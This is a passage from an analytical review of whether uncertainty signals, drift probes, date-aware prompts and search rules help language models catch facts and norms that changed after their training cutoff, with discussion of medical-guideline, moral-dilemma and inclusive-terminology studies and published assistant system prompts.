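Suppose, for example, that 20% of the answers to unchanged questions are correct and 80% are made up, while 30% of the answers to changed questions are stale and 70% are made up. If every correct answer has an entropy of 1, every stale answer 2 and every made-up answer 3, entropy separates stale from correct answers perfectly, but its AUROC for distinguishing changed from unchanged questions is 0.48.

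Entropy separates stale recalls from correct answers far from perfectly. Elbadry and colleagues report that 55% of stale recalls fell below an entropy threshold set at the 80th percentile, ranging from 37% to 72% across models. If the percentile refers to the correct answers, as seems likely from the numbers, the threshold flagged 20% of correct answers and 45% of stale recalls. A useless signal would have flagged 20% of both. They also found that models were more confident in 31% of stale recalls than in the median correct answer, where a useless signal would give 50%. If both groups' entropies followed bell curves of equal width, the 31% figure would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64.

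So an uncertainty trigger would catch some stale recalls and miss many. But a stale recall was already wrong at the cutoff, and the model may be unsure because its training text also contained the successor's name. Obsolete-current answers were right at the cutoff, so the training text need not contain any such conflict, and Elbadry and colleagues give no entropy figures for them. Their experiment therefore does not show, even for facts, how often uncertainty would catch these answers, which matter most here.

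They also propose a mechanism for this confidence. Each layer of a model raises or lowers the scores of the words it might write next, and they tracked how one type of component contributed across the layers. The patterns for stale recalls and confabulations were very similar, with correlations from 0.82 to nearly 1.00. They think this explains why a model's confidence cannot be used to tell the two apart. But mean entropy does differ, at 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for confabulations, and they do not report the same comparison for correct answers. The confidence also fits a simpler explanation, that training rewards a model for predicting its training text, where the old answer was usually right, and does not measure how long an answer will stay right.

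### What could the drift probe be detecting?

The drift probe's score depends only on the model's weights and the question, so the argument from two histories applies to it. If Paris Saint-Germain had kept its coach from September 2022, Llama-2 would have the same hidden state when asked about 2026, and the probe would give the same score. An AUROC of 0.95 must therefore come from forecasting, from gaps between the assumed and actual cutoffs, or from some quirk of the data, because the probe cannot detect events the model never saw.

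Forecasting alone could separate many of the changed answers from the unchanged ones. Teams change coaches more often than owners. Pennsylvania limits its governors to two consecutive terms, so text from before September 2022 was enough to establish that Tom Wolf would not be governor in 2024. As an invented example, suppose that half the questions concern coaches and half concern owners, and that 80% of the coaches and 10% of the owners have changed. A rule that labels every coach "changed" and every owner "unchanged" would have an AUROC of 0.85, within the range that the drift probe achieved.

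The year in the question also helps the probe. Restricting the test to years after the cutoff weakens this clue but does not remove it, because Llama-2's questions still span several years, and a post is more likely to have a new holder after three years than after one. Elbadry and colleagues' experiments show that information about the year reaches the end of the question, just before the answer the probe reads. They ran the same question with two different years and copied a single hidden state from one run into the other. At the best layer, this restored 84% to 100% of the preference for the original answer.

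They did not report how well a classifier would do with only the year and the type of post, so it is hard to say how much the hidden states add to what anyone could work out from the question and the date. Fierro and colleagues used a control for a similar purpose, based only on the words of the question.

Elbadry and colleagues ran an experiment meant to rule out such explanations. They chose posts whose holder changed between two models' cutoffs and asked both models the same questions. For example, a coach appointed in 2023 took the post after Llama-2's cutoff (September 2022) but before Gemma-2-9B's (June 2024), so the answer has changed since the cutoff only for Llama-2. Llama-2's probe gave the higher score with probability 0.996, and the figure ranged from 0.975 to 0.998 over twelve pairs of models. Since the questions were identical, they conclude that the probe must be responding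 to each model's own state of knowledge.

But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that already reflected that model's cutoff. One probe could learn that 2024 is late enough for a coach to have changed, and the other could learn that it is not, without either detecting a particular change. Gemma's training text could also include the coach's appointment in 2023, which would justify a lower score. The lower score would then show that the later model had been trained on text about the change, not that the earlier model contained any sign of it.

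The test probably also included many questions the probes had trained on. One pair of models was compared on 985 questions, but a held-out fifth of the full set would contain only about 700, so some must have come from outside it. This overlap would help explain why the results are even better than the probes' scores on unseen facts.

A stricter test would use posts of the same type, asked about in the same year, whose holders had served equally long at the cutoff. Some holders would have lost the job unexpectedly after the cutoff, and others would have kept it. If the two-histories argument is right, the probe should score close to 0.5.

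Another experiment by Elbadry and colleagues fits the forecasting explanation. Using only questions about heads of government, they computed a direction in the hidden states that runs from correct answers toward stale recalls. Removing it changed none of Llama-2's 300 answers. Adding a large amount of it made the stale name less likely and, in most models, the current holder's name somewhat more likely. Because they saw similar shifts with other kinds of answers, they concluded that the direction represents competition among possible holders, not staleness in particular. A post with many past holders would produce plenty of competition, and its holder would also be likely to change again.

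A forecast would still be valuable because uncertainty triggers leave out the survival probability, but Elbadry and colleagues do not test whether it would improve a search system. They say in their discussion of related work that triggering searches with the drift signal gives comparable accuracy with less retrieval, and they refer the reader to their results section. Neither that section nor the appendix contains such an experiment.

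### From office-holders to norms

All of these results concern facts. Elbadry and colleagues leave changes in norms, contested facts and shifts in scientific consensus for future work, and they note that their results may not hold for the largest models. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) gives a reason for that caution. It studied how models resolve conflicts between knowledge from different times, and found that small models rarely detected the conflict, while larger ones detected it but failed to act on their own judgments about which facts can change. A larger model might therefore predict change better and still give the old answer.

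A probe trained on office-holders would also have fewer clues in a request like the clinic notice, which names no year and so doesn't show how much time has passed. The probe can learn how long a coach lasts from thousands of past replacements at football clubs, whereas the disease had been called "monkeypox" since 1970. To train a drift probe for norms, researchers would need many norms with the dates on which they changed. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) comes closer to this than the other studies, with two sets of questions that test whether models have memorized outdated medical knowledge, including recommendations that have changed with new research.

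## How do questions about norms differ from the factual questions tested so far?

Norms are often less clear-cut than facts such as who coaches Paris Saint-Germain. The club has one head coach on any given day and announces when he leaves. The answer is the same for users in Paris and Jakarta, and anyone who wants it has to ask. With norms, however, people may disagree, and change may take years. A change may reach one community and not another, and a request may depend on a norm without mentioning it.

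### Disagreement can look like ignorance

A model may be evenly split between two answers because it has not learned which one everyone who knows the subject agrees on, or because it has learned, correctly, that informed people are divided. The first is usually called epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty, although *Position* (2025) points out that researchers define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways. A search can find the agreed answer in the first case, but in the second it will find that people disagree.

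Entropy adds the two together. Let *p* be the shares of informed people who would give each answer, and let 𝔼 be an average over what the model thinks those shares might be:

$$\underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}[p])}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}[p]) - \mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

The model's total uncertainty is 0.69 both when it is sure that people split evenly and when it is sure that they agree but has no idea on which answer. In the first case, all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement among people, and in the second, all of it comes from the model's ignorance. A trigger based only on the total starts a search in both cases. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), which concerns models that stand in for human graders, separates the two parts using labels that experts have already supplied.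 An assistant has no such labels for most of what its users ask.

Research on factual questions can mostly ignore ambiguous questions and conflicting labels. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), which scores whether a model knows an answer, assumes that its question sets contain few of either and treats those few as negligible. This is reasonable for questions such as who directed a film, but not for questions about norms, such as whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth.

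### How unsure are models about moral dilemmas?

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* with a survey called MoralChoice. They gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting him. In the other 680 neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die. They presented each scenario in six forms (three wordings, each with the actions in both orders), sampled five or ten answers per form, and computed the entropy of the choices. Their figures imply that they measured entropy in bits, where an even split between the two actions scores 1 and an 80–20 split scores about 0.7.

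In MoralChoice, most models confidently chose the better action in the clear scenarios and were unsure in the ambiguous ones. A model that searches when it is unsure would therefore have searched mainly on the ambiguous scenarios. In a scenario about assisted dying, for example, a search could find out whether it is legal where the mother lives, but it would not tell her child what to do. The model would rarely have searched on the clear scenarios, which is fine as long as the norms behind them have not changed, and MoralChoice has no scenarios where they have.

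Some of the measured uncertainty came from how the question was posed, not from the moral choice. Three small OpenAI models appeared uncertain even in the clear scenarios because their answers changed with the wording and the order of the options. Within any one form of the question, they were quite certain. For example, a model that always picks the first action has an entropy of 0 within each form and 1 across all six. A trigger usually gets a request in only one form, so it would not detect this inconsistency.

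Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences in most of the ambiguous scenarios too, with an average entropy of about 0.7. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had caused this. Later work also suggests that models favor one answer where people are divided. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' verdicts on dilemmas with people's and found that they matched well where nearly everyone agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, the GPT models' share of verdicts differed from the human share by about 0.34 on average, roughly the gap between an 84–16 split and a 50–50 one. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models hesitated less than people over which patient should receive a transplant.

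Newer models may thus run fewer useless searches on dilemmas than the models of 2023. But for the same reason, a model's low uncertainty is poor evidence that a question is settled, let alone that it will stay settled.

Entropy on a moral question partly predicts whether a model will change its verdict when the scenario is altered. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to reverse their verdict on an altered scenario if their verdicts on the original were mixed, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for a DeepSeek model. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested newer models on the MoralChoice scenarios and found that irrelevant details could shift some of their choices. But both experiments changed only the text of the scenarios, not the norms.

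### Norms that are halfway through a change

Programmers long used "master" and "slave" for a controlling component and the ones it controls, and "whitelist" for a list of what a system lets in. In 2020 the code-hosting site GitHub replaced "master" with "main" as the default name for the primary version of new projects. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, and several companies also founded an initiative to replace such terms. *From Codebases to LLMs* (Tan, Rahman and Tan, 2026) tracked the use of terms on the initiative's list in 169 projects that began in 2018 or earlier. Their use fell from 1.18 per 1,000 names in the code before 2020 to 0.62 from 2022 on. Nearly all of the fall came in 2020 and 2021, and the rate has been flat since.

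It is hard to say when this norm changed. The initiative's recommendation dates from about 2020, and an international engineering standard on inclusive terms dates from June 2025. Practice has moved about halfway and stopped, and the US standards agency NIST has withdrawn its own guidance. A survival probability depends on how we define "changed", and each of these developments would give a different number.

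An unwritten norm may have no identifiable date of change. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared a survey from 2000–2003 with one from 2023–2024 to measure how everyday norms had changed. The surveys have 26 societies and 120 scenarios in common, and each scenario places a behavior, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in a particular situation. Two surveys twenty years apart can show that a norm has changed but not in which year, so they give no date to compare with a model's cutoff.

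Some legal standards also change in this way. Courts judge negligence partly by what a reasonable person would do, and a model's answer to that question can go out of date without any new court ruling. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which used models to simulate ordinary people's judgments of reasonableness, warns that such models reflect past majorities.

### Changed for whom?

The World Health Organization and US agencies now use different names for mpox, so whether "monkeypox" is outdated depends on which organization's usage the writer must follow. Language reform is also uneven across countries. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) reports that the Swedish Academy's dictionary now includes the gender-neutral pronoun "hen", while Spain's Royal Academy has defended the masculine as the default for mixed groups. Even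 within one profession, people surveyed for *The Perception and Impact of Non-inclusive Language in Software Artifacts* (2026) were divided over whether the old programming terms were harmful.

Models represent differences in norms between societies poorly. Eriksson and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimate how people in 90 societies would rate 150 everyday scenarios, and compared the estimates with ratings from about 25,000 people. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did, and correlated only weakly with how strict each society actually was (0.23 to 0.33 on average). When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second closest.

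A user in Lagos who asks how to address an elder in a letter may therefore get an American convention. If the model is confident in that answer, a trigger based on uncertainty will not prompt a lookup. A trigger based on likely change could also fail, because it would need a separate estimate for each community of the probability that a norm still holds, and a way to tell which community the request concerns. When the model is unsure because it has learned different norms for two communities, asking the user may be the most useful next step, but none of the triggers described so far can do that.

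The variety also makes it harder to show that a model is out of date. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, asked 11 models how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb and compared their answers with those of 100 Americans. Nine models' answers were closest to those of people aged 18 to 29. But the people answered in 2019 and 2020, and the models in August 2024. A model that disagrees with such a survey may have learned the views of a different group or a newer norm than the survey recorded.

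*Reading the Room* (2026) concludes that norms change too fast, and vary too much between communities, for knowledge from training to stay accurate. It instead tests whether models can infer a group's rules by observing which behavior its members punish. That might suit a model that works in one office for months, but a model asked to draft a single letter has no chance to observe the group.

### Norms that nobody asked about

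When someone asks who coaches a team, the answer is a name, and the system can check the probability of that name. In a letter, norms affect the greeting, the tone, the choice of terms and what is left out. Omissions are particularly hard to detect with a trigger based on token probabilities. For example, a good patient leaflet gives both names during the transition from "PCOS" to "PMOS". If the model writes only "PCOS", its mistake is a missing phrase, and the system has no probability for a phrase the model never wrote.

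Tests of cultural norms have mostly avoided this difficulty. *Cultural Compass* (2026) notes that most of them use true-or-false statements or multiple choice, so the question itself makes it clear that a norm is at issue.

Tan and colleagues ran a small test closer to ordinary use. They took 14 functions whose names contained "master", "slave" or "whitelist", hid the term, and asked four models to guess it from the remaining code, without mentioning inclusive naming. As a check on the method, they also tested four functions containing "abort", which has no accepted replacement. The table omits the "abort" functions.

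| Model | Old term was the first guess | Old term was among three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

The campaign against these terms began years before the models' training ended, so this is not silent norm drift. The models' training data very likely included both the old terms and the new ones, and the models often suggested the inclusive alternative. The training data may also have included the original code, which would favor the old term. If the models' probabilities are also split between the old and new terms, an uncertainty trigger could fire on these names. A model trained before 2020 would have had far less basis for predicting "allowlist", so it would have been less uncertain. The trigger may therefore respond best to changes that the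 training text already records, where a search is least needed. Nobody has measured this, because Tan and colleagues collected ranked guesses rather than probabilities.

### Medical guidelines, where the change has a date

Professional guidelines are the norms that most resemble facts, because a named body issues them, each version has a date, and the old advice can be compared with the new. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test called TempoMed-Bench from medical guidelines. They collected about 23,000 articles and used a language model to link successive guidelines from the same organization on the same topic and extract recommendations that had changed. This gave 721 multiple-choice questions, each with five options: the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible but wrong answers, and "I don't know".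 The table shows how often four of the 14 models chose each option, in percent.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Distractors (both) | "I don't know" | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

GPT-5 chose the outdated advice about ten times as often as it chose the average distractor. If it had been guessing, it should have chosen the three wrong options at more similar rates, so it had probably learned the old recommendation.

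"I don't know" is a crude measure of uncertainty. If that answer had triggered a search, GPT-5 would have searched on 2.5% of the questions and on none of the 15% where it gave outdated advice. GPT-4o was much more hesitant and gave outdated advice half as often, but it also gave current advice less often. Of the answers that made a recommendation, 14% were outdated for GPT-4o, compared with 17% for GPT-5 and 19% for GPT-4.1. As far as a comparison of different models can show, hesitation removed outdated answers only somewhat more often than current ones.

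Many of these errors are not silent norm drift either. The current guidelines date from 2008 to 2026, so the models could have learned much of the new advice in training. The questions also include the guideline's year, which a patient or a busy doctor would rarely mention.

Accuracy fell steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in training text because they have had more time to accumulate citations. A model's idea of current practice may therefore be years older than its cutoff, and a trigger that counts survival from the cutoff would start counting too late. It is more puzzling that accuracy did not collapse for guidelines issued after the cutoff. The models may have already read about the published trials that usually precede guidelines, or the current option may look more sensible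 than the outdated one.

The models also had trouble attaching advice to dates. When asked about the older guideline by year, they were 25% to 54% as accurate as they had been on current advice. In a further test, Guan and colleagues asked whether a recommendation held in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at the right time in 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern.

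Search tools did not reliably improve accuracy on current advice. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set of tools and fell to 76.6% with another, while GPT-4.1's moved by about one point either way. The 79.7% starting figure is higher than the one in the table, apparently because it excludes invalid answers and "I don't know". In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the system had found the right guideline, but also other documents that conflicted with it.

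Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied that conflict with 317 dated reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. The legal changes they describe include the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, the doctrine under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for forty years. Without retrieval, all 12 models were at or near perfect accuracy on long-settled medical reversals but did worse on recent ones, where GPT-4o got 76% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 87%. Some of the gap may come from difficulty, since the two sets contain different questions. They made this comparison only for medicine, so we don't yet know how far models' memory of law lags behind the courts.

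A Llama model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 30% of the time when given a genuine but outdated document, and a Qwen model did so 37% of the time, even with no instruction to trust the document. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. The effect of outdated documents matters for any lookup trigger because superseded guidelines and old style guides stay online, so a search for a norm can easily return the version the model already remembers.

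### What carries over from facts to norms

No published study, at least among preprints, appears to measure how confident models are, or how often they search, on questions of etiquette, terminology or ethics whose answers changed after the cutoff. In 2025, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* observed that researchers had worked extensively on updating models' facts but little on updating their norms. TempoMed-Bench comes closest to measuring confidence on such questions, through its "I don't know" option, but it covers medical changes, many of which predate the cutoff, and does not record whether a model would have chosen to search.

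The argument from two histories applies fully to norms, since a model cannot detect from its weights that a committee has renamed a disease, just as it cannot detect that a club has sacked its coach. For codified norms, as for facts, the chance that a model's answer is still right is the chance that it was right at the cutoff multiplied by the chance that the norm has not changed since, provided that one specifies whose norm it is and what counts as a change. The guideline results suggest that models give outdated advice with little sign of doubt, much as they do with outdated facts.

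The triggers' performance on factual questions does not predict their performance on questions about norms. An AUROC from quiz questions reflects how well a score detects missing knowledge, but on moral questions the same score also rises with disagreement. A drift probe trained on office-holders does not show how long a form of address lasts. Some norms are also harder to check than facts. A system can compare a clinical recommendation with the latest guideline, but if it looks up the right tone for a letter of condolence to a colleague abroad, it may find several pages of conflicting advice, none of them official and some of them older than the model.

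## Does telling a model the date and when to search help?

Date-aware prompting is meant to account for the survival probability, which uncertainty triggers leave out. The developer writes today's date, and often the cutoff, into the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. An earlier version of *System prompts*, a documentation page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, listed the current date among the things the company's apps supply at the start of every conversation.

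A model that knows both the current date and when its training text ends can work out how much time has passed. It still has to recognize what kind of answer it is about to give and estimate how quickly such answers change. If its training text ends in September 2022 and it is now October 2024, the model should doubt its answer about who coaches a football club, but it has much less reason to doubt a disease name that has been in use since 1970.

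Telling a model the date can improve its forecast of whether a norm has changed, and the forecast is useful if it leads the model to search. Only a search can show whether a specific change happened, such as WHO renaming monkeypox.

### A date and four examples

Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024), in *RetrievalQA*, ran an early test of whether giving a model the date helps it decide when to search. They took 9,336 questions from five existing datasets, had GPT-4 answer them from memory, and kept the 1,271 where its answer had no words in common with the right one, so in principle every remaining question needs a search. None of these questions concerns a norm, and only 242 concern recent events, most of them from weekly news quizzes published between October 2023 and January 2024. The other 1,029 concern things a model is unlikely to have learned, such as the occupation of a little-known person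 or an entry in an invented diary.

Their plain prompt asks the model whether it needs external resources, such as a search engine, to answer the question correctly, and allows only a yes or no. This avoids having to choose a threshold, which can greatly change how often a model searches. On the same questions, Self-RAG searched every time with its threshold at 0.25, 23% of the time at 0.5, and never at 0.75.

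The improved prompt, called TA-ARE (for "time-aware adaptive retrieval"), adds two ingredients:

- **The date.** The prompt opens with "Today is" and the current date. It does not include the model's cutoff, so the model has to know that for itself.
- **Four worked examples.** Two are questions marked as needing a search. The system picks them for their similarity to the user's question, from a pool of obscure questions that a model had answered wrongly. The other two are marked as needing no search, and almost any model could answer them (one asks for the capital of France).

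Zhang and colleagues added the date to the prompt because questions about the news often contain words like "last week", which are hard to interpret without it. Across five models, the full prompt raised the search rate by an average of 14.9 percentage points and the share of right answers by 6.7 points. They also tested each part of the prompt alone. The table shows how often each model searched, in percent, where 100 would be ideal.

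| Model | Plain prompt | Date only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 39.1 | 73.8 | 90.9 | 54.1 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 94.1 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 95.5 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 80.3 | 90.0 | 47.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.3 | 36.7 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4 (250 questions) | 67.6 | 70.0 | 86.0 | 83.2 |
| Average | 66.1 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |

The small models' results vary so much that they are hard to interpret. For the two largest models, nearly all the improvement came from the examples. The date alone made GPT-3.5 search less often and GPT-4 only slightly more often, and both did a little better with the examples alone than with the examples and the date.

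This result is weaker evidence against giving the model the date than it seems, because about four-fifths of the questions have answers that do not depend on the date. For example, knowing that it is 2024 does not help a model decide whether to look up a minor politician. The comparison by ingredient does not separate the news questions from the rest, so we cannot tell how much the date helped on the questions where it was expected to help.

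A second problem is that a prompt can score well on these questions just by making a model search more. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues added 1,514 questions that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could answer from memory. On the combined set, the average gain in correct search decisions fell from 14.9 points to 1.6. The published totals imply that GPT-3.5's rate of needless searches rose from about 29% to 49%. For GPT-4, it rose from about 16% to 30% if its sample contained equal numbers of both kinds of question. GPT-4's needless searches therefore rose nearly as much as its useful ones, so TA-ARE mostly made it search more often and did little to improve its decisions about when to search. Some extra searching might be worthwhile to catch changed norms, but a developer could also get it by triggering searches at random.

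Most of the remaining errors came after the decision to search, because either the fetched documents did not contain the answer or the model failed to use them. With TA-ARE, GPT-3.5 searched on 86.3% of the original questions and got 35.8% right. Searching every time would have raised that only to 38.2%. The scoring was also generous enough to count "Montreal, Canada" as right for a 2024 conference held in Vancouver, because the accepted answers included "Canada".

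### Searches that follow the wording

Like the worked examples and the date in the prompt, the user's own words can set off a search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, measured this in five commercial products, each with its vendor's search tool. They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions with a language model's help. Half ask about details from news articles published on November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' cutoffs as far as outsiders can tell. The other half ask about common knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question includes "not enough information" as a fifth option.

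GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast separated the two halves well. They searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 1% of the common-knowledge ones. But 117 of the 200 news questions contained a temporal cue, such as a recent year, "November", "latest" or "today", compared with one of the common-knowledge questions. Splitting the news questions by cue gives these search rates:

| Product | With a temporal cue | Without one |
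|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62% | 66% |

By these figures, 15 of the 17 searches GPT-5 mini skipped on news questions were on questions without a cue word, as were 19 of the 20 that Grok skipped. Both products plainly use more than cue words, since a rule based only on those words would have searched on just 58% of the news questions. Mistral Small seems to depend much more on the cue. It skipped 152 searches in all and chose "not enough information" in 90 of those cases, although its search tool could have supplied the information.

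Skipping a search did less harm than one might expect. For GPT-5 mini and Grok, only two skipped searches each led to a wrong answer, while 11 led to a correct one and the rest to "not enough information". Many of the answers could be guessed. One question asks on which of four dates in 2025 a share price peaked, and the answer is the latest.

The study has serious flaws, most of which Pathirage and Srijomkwan report themselves:

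- **The prompts differed.** The intended prompt allowed a search only for "current, real-time information" or for "obscure facts you do not know". GPT-5 mini never received that sentence, or any of the shared system prompt. Grok received it along with a stray instruction about extracting invoice data.
- **One search indicator did not work.** The test software recorded a search for Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 400 questions whatever the model did, which is why Gemini is missing from the table. Nobody checked the other indicators against the raw output, and Haiku's is particularly doubtful.
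- **The cue comparison came afterward.** Pathirage and Srijomkwan defined the cues after seeing the results. The questions with and without cues are also different questions, so they may differ in other ways. A cleaner test would ask the same question twice and remove only the cue.
- **The questions are uneven.** No person validated them. Some refer to "the article" without naming it, and at least one answer key has the wrong date. Each product answered each question only once.

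None of the prompts that Pathirage and Srijomkwan print contains the current date, which may have mattered. In 31 of the 79 cases where Haiku chose "not enough information" after an apparent search, its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. They suspect that the search results never reached the step that wrote the answer. Even so, a date in the prompt would have made clear that November 2025 was not in the future.

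The rates of 77% and 82% probably overstate how often these products would catch silent norm drift, because the news questions without a cue still ask for details that the models never learned. A model asked about an unfamiliar company's results has a gap in its memory and some chance of detecting it. A model asked to write about monkeypox has an answer ready. To the model, a request like that looks more like the common-knowledge questions, where GPT-5 mini and Grok searched 1% of the time. The study rightly counts that restraint as a success, since the questions' answers had not changed. If one of the answers had changed without the model's knowledge, the same restraint would have produced a stale answer. (This is an inference from facts to norms, as the study did not include questions about norms that had changed.)

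### What developers publish

Developers can also write rules about when to search. OpenAI's help page for developers describes web search as a way to bridge the gap between a model's cutoff and current events. That description fits a disease's new name for about a week, while the change is news, but clinics need the name just as much afterward.

Anthropic publishes far more detail than this, but its *System prompts* page now states that it covers only one version of the prompt for each current model, which some chats use when web search is off. The page does not include the versions for chats with search on. The published prompts therefore mostly contain rules about when Claude should warn that it may be out of date and suggest a search, rather than when it should run one.

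The latest prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that gives the prompt in English, is dated November 9, 2026. It sets the model's reliable cutoff at the end of May 2026 and has a slot for the current date and time. Claude is to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would when talking to someone from today. Three rules cover outdated knowledge:

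1. On current news, with officeholders as the example, Claude gives what it last knew, notes that this may be outdated and points to web search.
2. If it is not certain that something it recalls is true and relevant, it admits this and suggests turning search on.
3. It does the same "wherever its knowledge could be superseded".

The first rule names a kind of topic, and the second is a written instruction to search when uncertain. Only the third is broad enough to include norms, but the model still has to judge what could be superseded, which is the hard part. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German page with an English prompt from September, has the same three rules and a cutoff one month later.

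Comparing the model to an informed person from the past helps show what such a prompt can do. If a doctor from September 2022 found herself in October 2024 and someone asked her whether "monkeypox" was still the recommended name, she would say that it was when she last heard, and that they had better check. If asked to draft a notice about monkeypox vaccination, she would probably just write it, perhaps with a warning that the advice on who should get the vaccine may have changed.

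A stated cutoff can mislead a model about changes made shortly before it. Monash University announced "PMOS" as the new name for PCOS on May 12, 2026, less than three weeks before the cutoff in the Opus 5 prompt. At most a few weeks of the model's training text could have used "PMOS", compared with decades of text that used "PCOS". Guan and colleagues found that accuracy on medical guidelines fell gradually for newer advice, which suggests that a model may well have learned the older standard better. Because the change falls within the period the model should reliably know, a model that counts only the time since its cutoff could conclude that it knows the current name and still write "PCOS".

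When search is on, Claude may receive much firmer instructions. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial comparison of two Claude prompts that a user posted online, shows a new section called "search_first" in April 2026. In copies that users have posted, the section tells Claude to search before answering "any factual question about the present-day world", even when it is confident. The examples are who holds a role, what something costs, whether a law still applies and what is newest in a category. These copies may contain errors or be out of date. If they are accurate, Anthropic has written an instruction aimed at the weakness of uncertainty triggers.

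Questions of etiquette and ethics fit awkwardly into that section. Whether a wedding guest may bring a companion is, in one sense, a factual question about the present-day world, because it concerns what people now accept. But it resembles none of the four examples, except perhaps the one about laws, and a model could easily treat it as a matter of timeless good manners. Under the published prompts, Claude should give substantive answers to moral questions and, on contested political topics, may give a fair overview of existing positions instead of its own opinion. The prompts include no rule to check whether those positions, or the accepted etiquette, have changed since the cutoff.

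Unofficial copies of other assistants' prompts also contain the opposite kind of rule, which discourages searching for common knowledge or for topics that the training text covers reliably. This saves time on questions like the capital of France. But for a model from September 2022, the name "monkeypox" would also have seemed reliably covered.

### Rules that name the thing to check

Two passages in the Opus 5 prompt cover specific standards that change or are easy to get wrong, and both apply whether or not the model has doubts.

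The first concerns over-the-counter medicines for children. If a user says that the medicine is for a child, and is not a health professional asking for work, Claude must find the product's label with web search and confirm it against an official copy, however confident it is of the dose. If it cannot search or find the label, it must not give a dose from memory. The reason given in the prompt is that a small error could harm an infant, not that labels might change, but following the rule would also catch a changed label.

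The second is a correction written by hand. The prompt directs Claude to one US eating disorder helpline instead of another that has permanently closed. This works even with search turned off and adds almost no overhead. But someone at Anthropic has to learn of the change and add a line, and a system prompt could not hold a line for every renamed disease, revised guideline and altered form of address.

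A developer could extend the first approach to norms by instructing the model to look up the current standard before it writes anything that depends on a recommended term, a professional guideline or a convention of etiquette. The table compares this instruction with the other kinds of prompt in a hypothetical case where the model from September 2022 receives each one in October 2024 and has a search tool. The predictions are based on the wording of the prompts, not on tests.

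| Prompt | "Is monkeypox still the recommended name?" | "Draft a clinic notice about monkeypox vaccination." | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the date and cutoff | Likely to search: "still" invites a comparison with the present | May search for who should get the vaccine, with no particular reason to check the name | Zhang and colleagues tested a date without a cutoff, on facts |
| Allows searches only for current information or obscure facts | Likely to search | Unlikely to check the name, which is neither news nor obscure | Pathirage and Srijomkwan used such a prompt, but did not compare it with another |
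| Requires searches for present-day facts, with a list of examples | Should search | Depends on whether the model treats a writing task as a factual question | Apparently no published test |
| Requires a check of terms, guidelines and conventions | Should search | Should search, if the model recognizes the disease's name as a term to check | Apparently no published test |

The evidence for the first row is also thin because the TA-ARE experiment left out the cutoff, and date-aware prompting would naturally include both the date and the cutoff. A benchmark in the next section supplied both, but that did not close the gap.

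The last row has one clear advantage over an uncertainty trigger because the model can apply it using knowledge from before the cutoff. The model only has to recognize that a clinic notice uses a disease name and that official bodies recommend disease names. It does not have to doubt the name "monkeypox" or predict that WHO will replace it.

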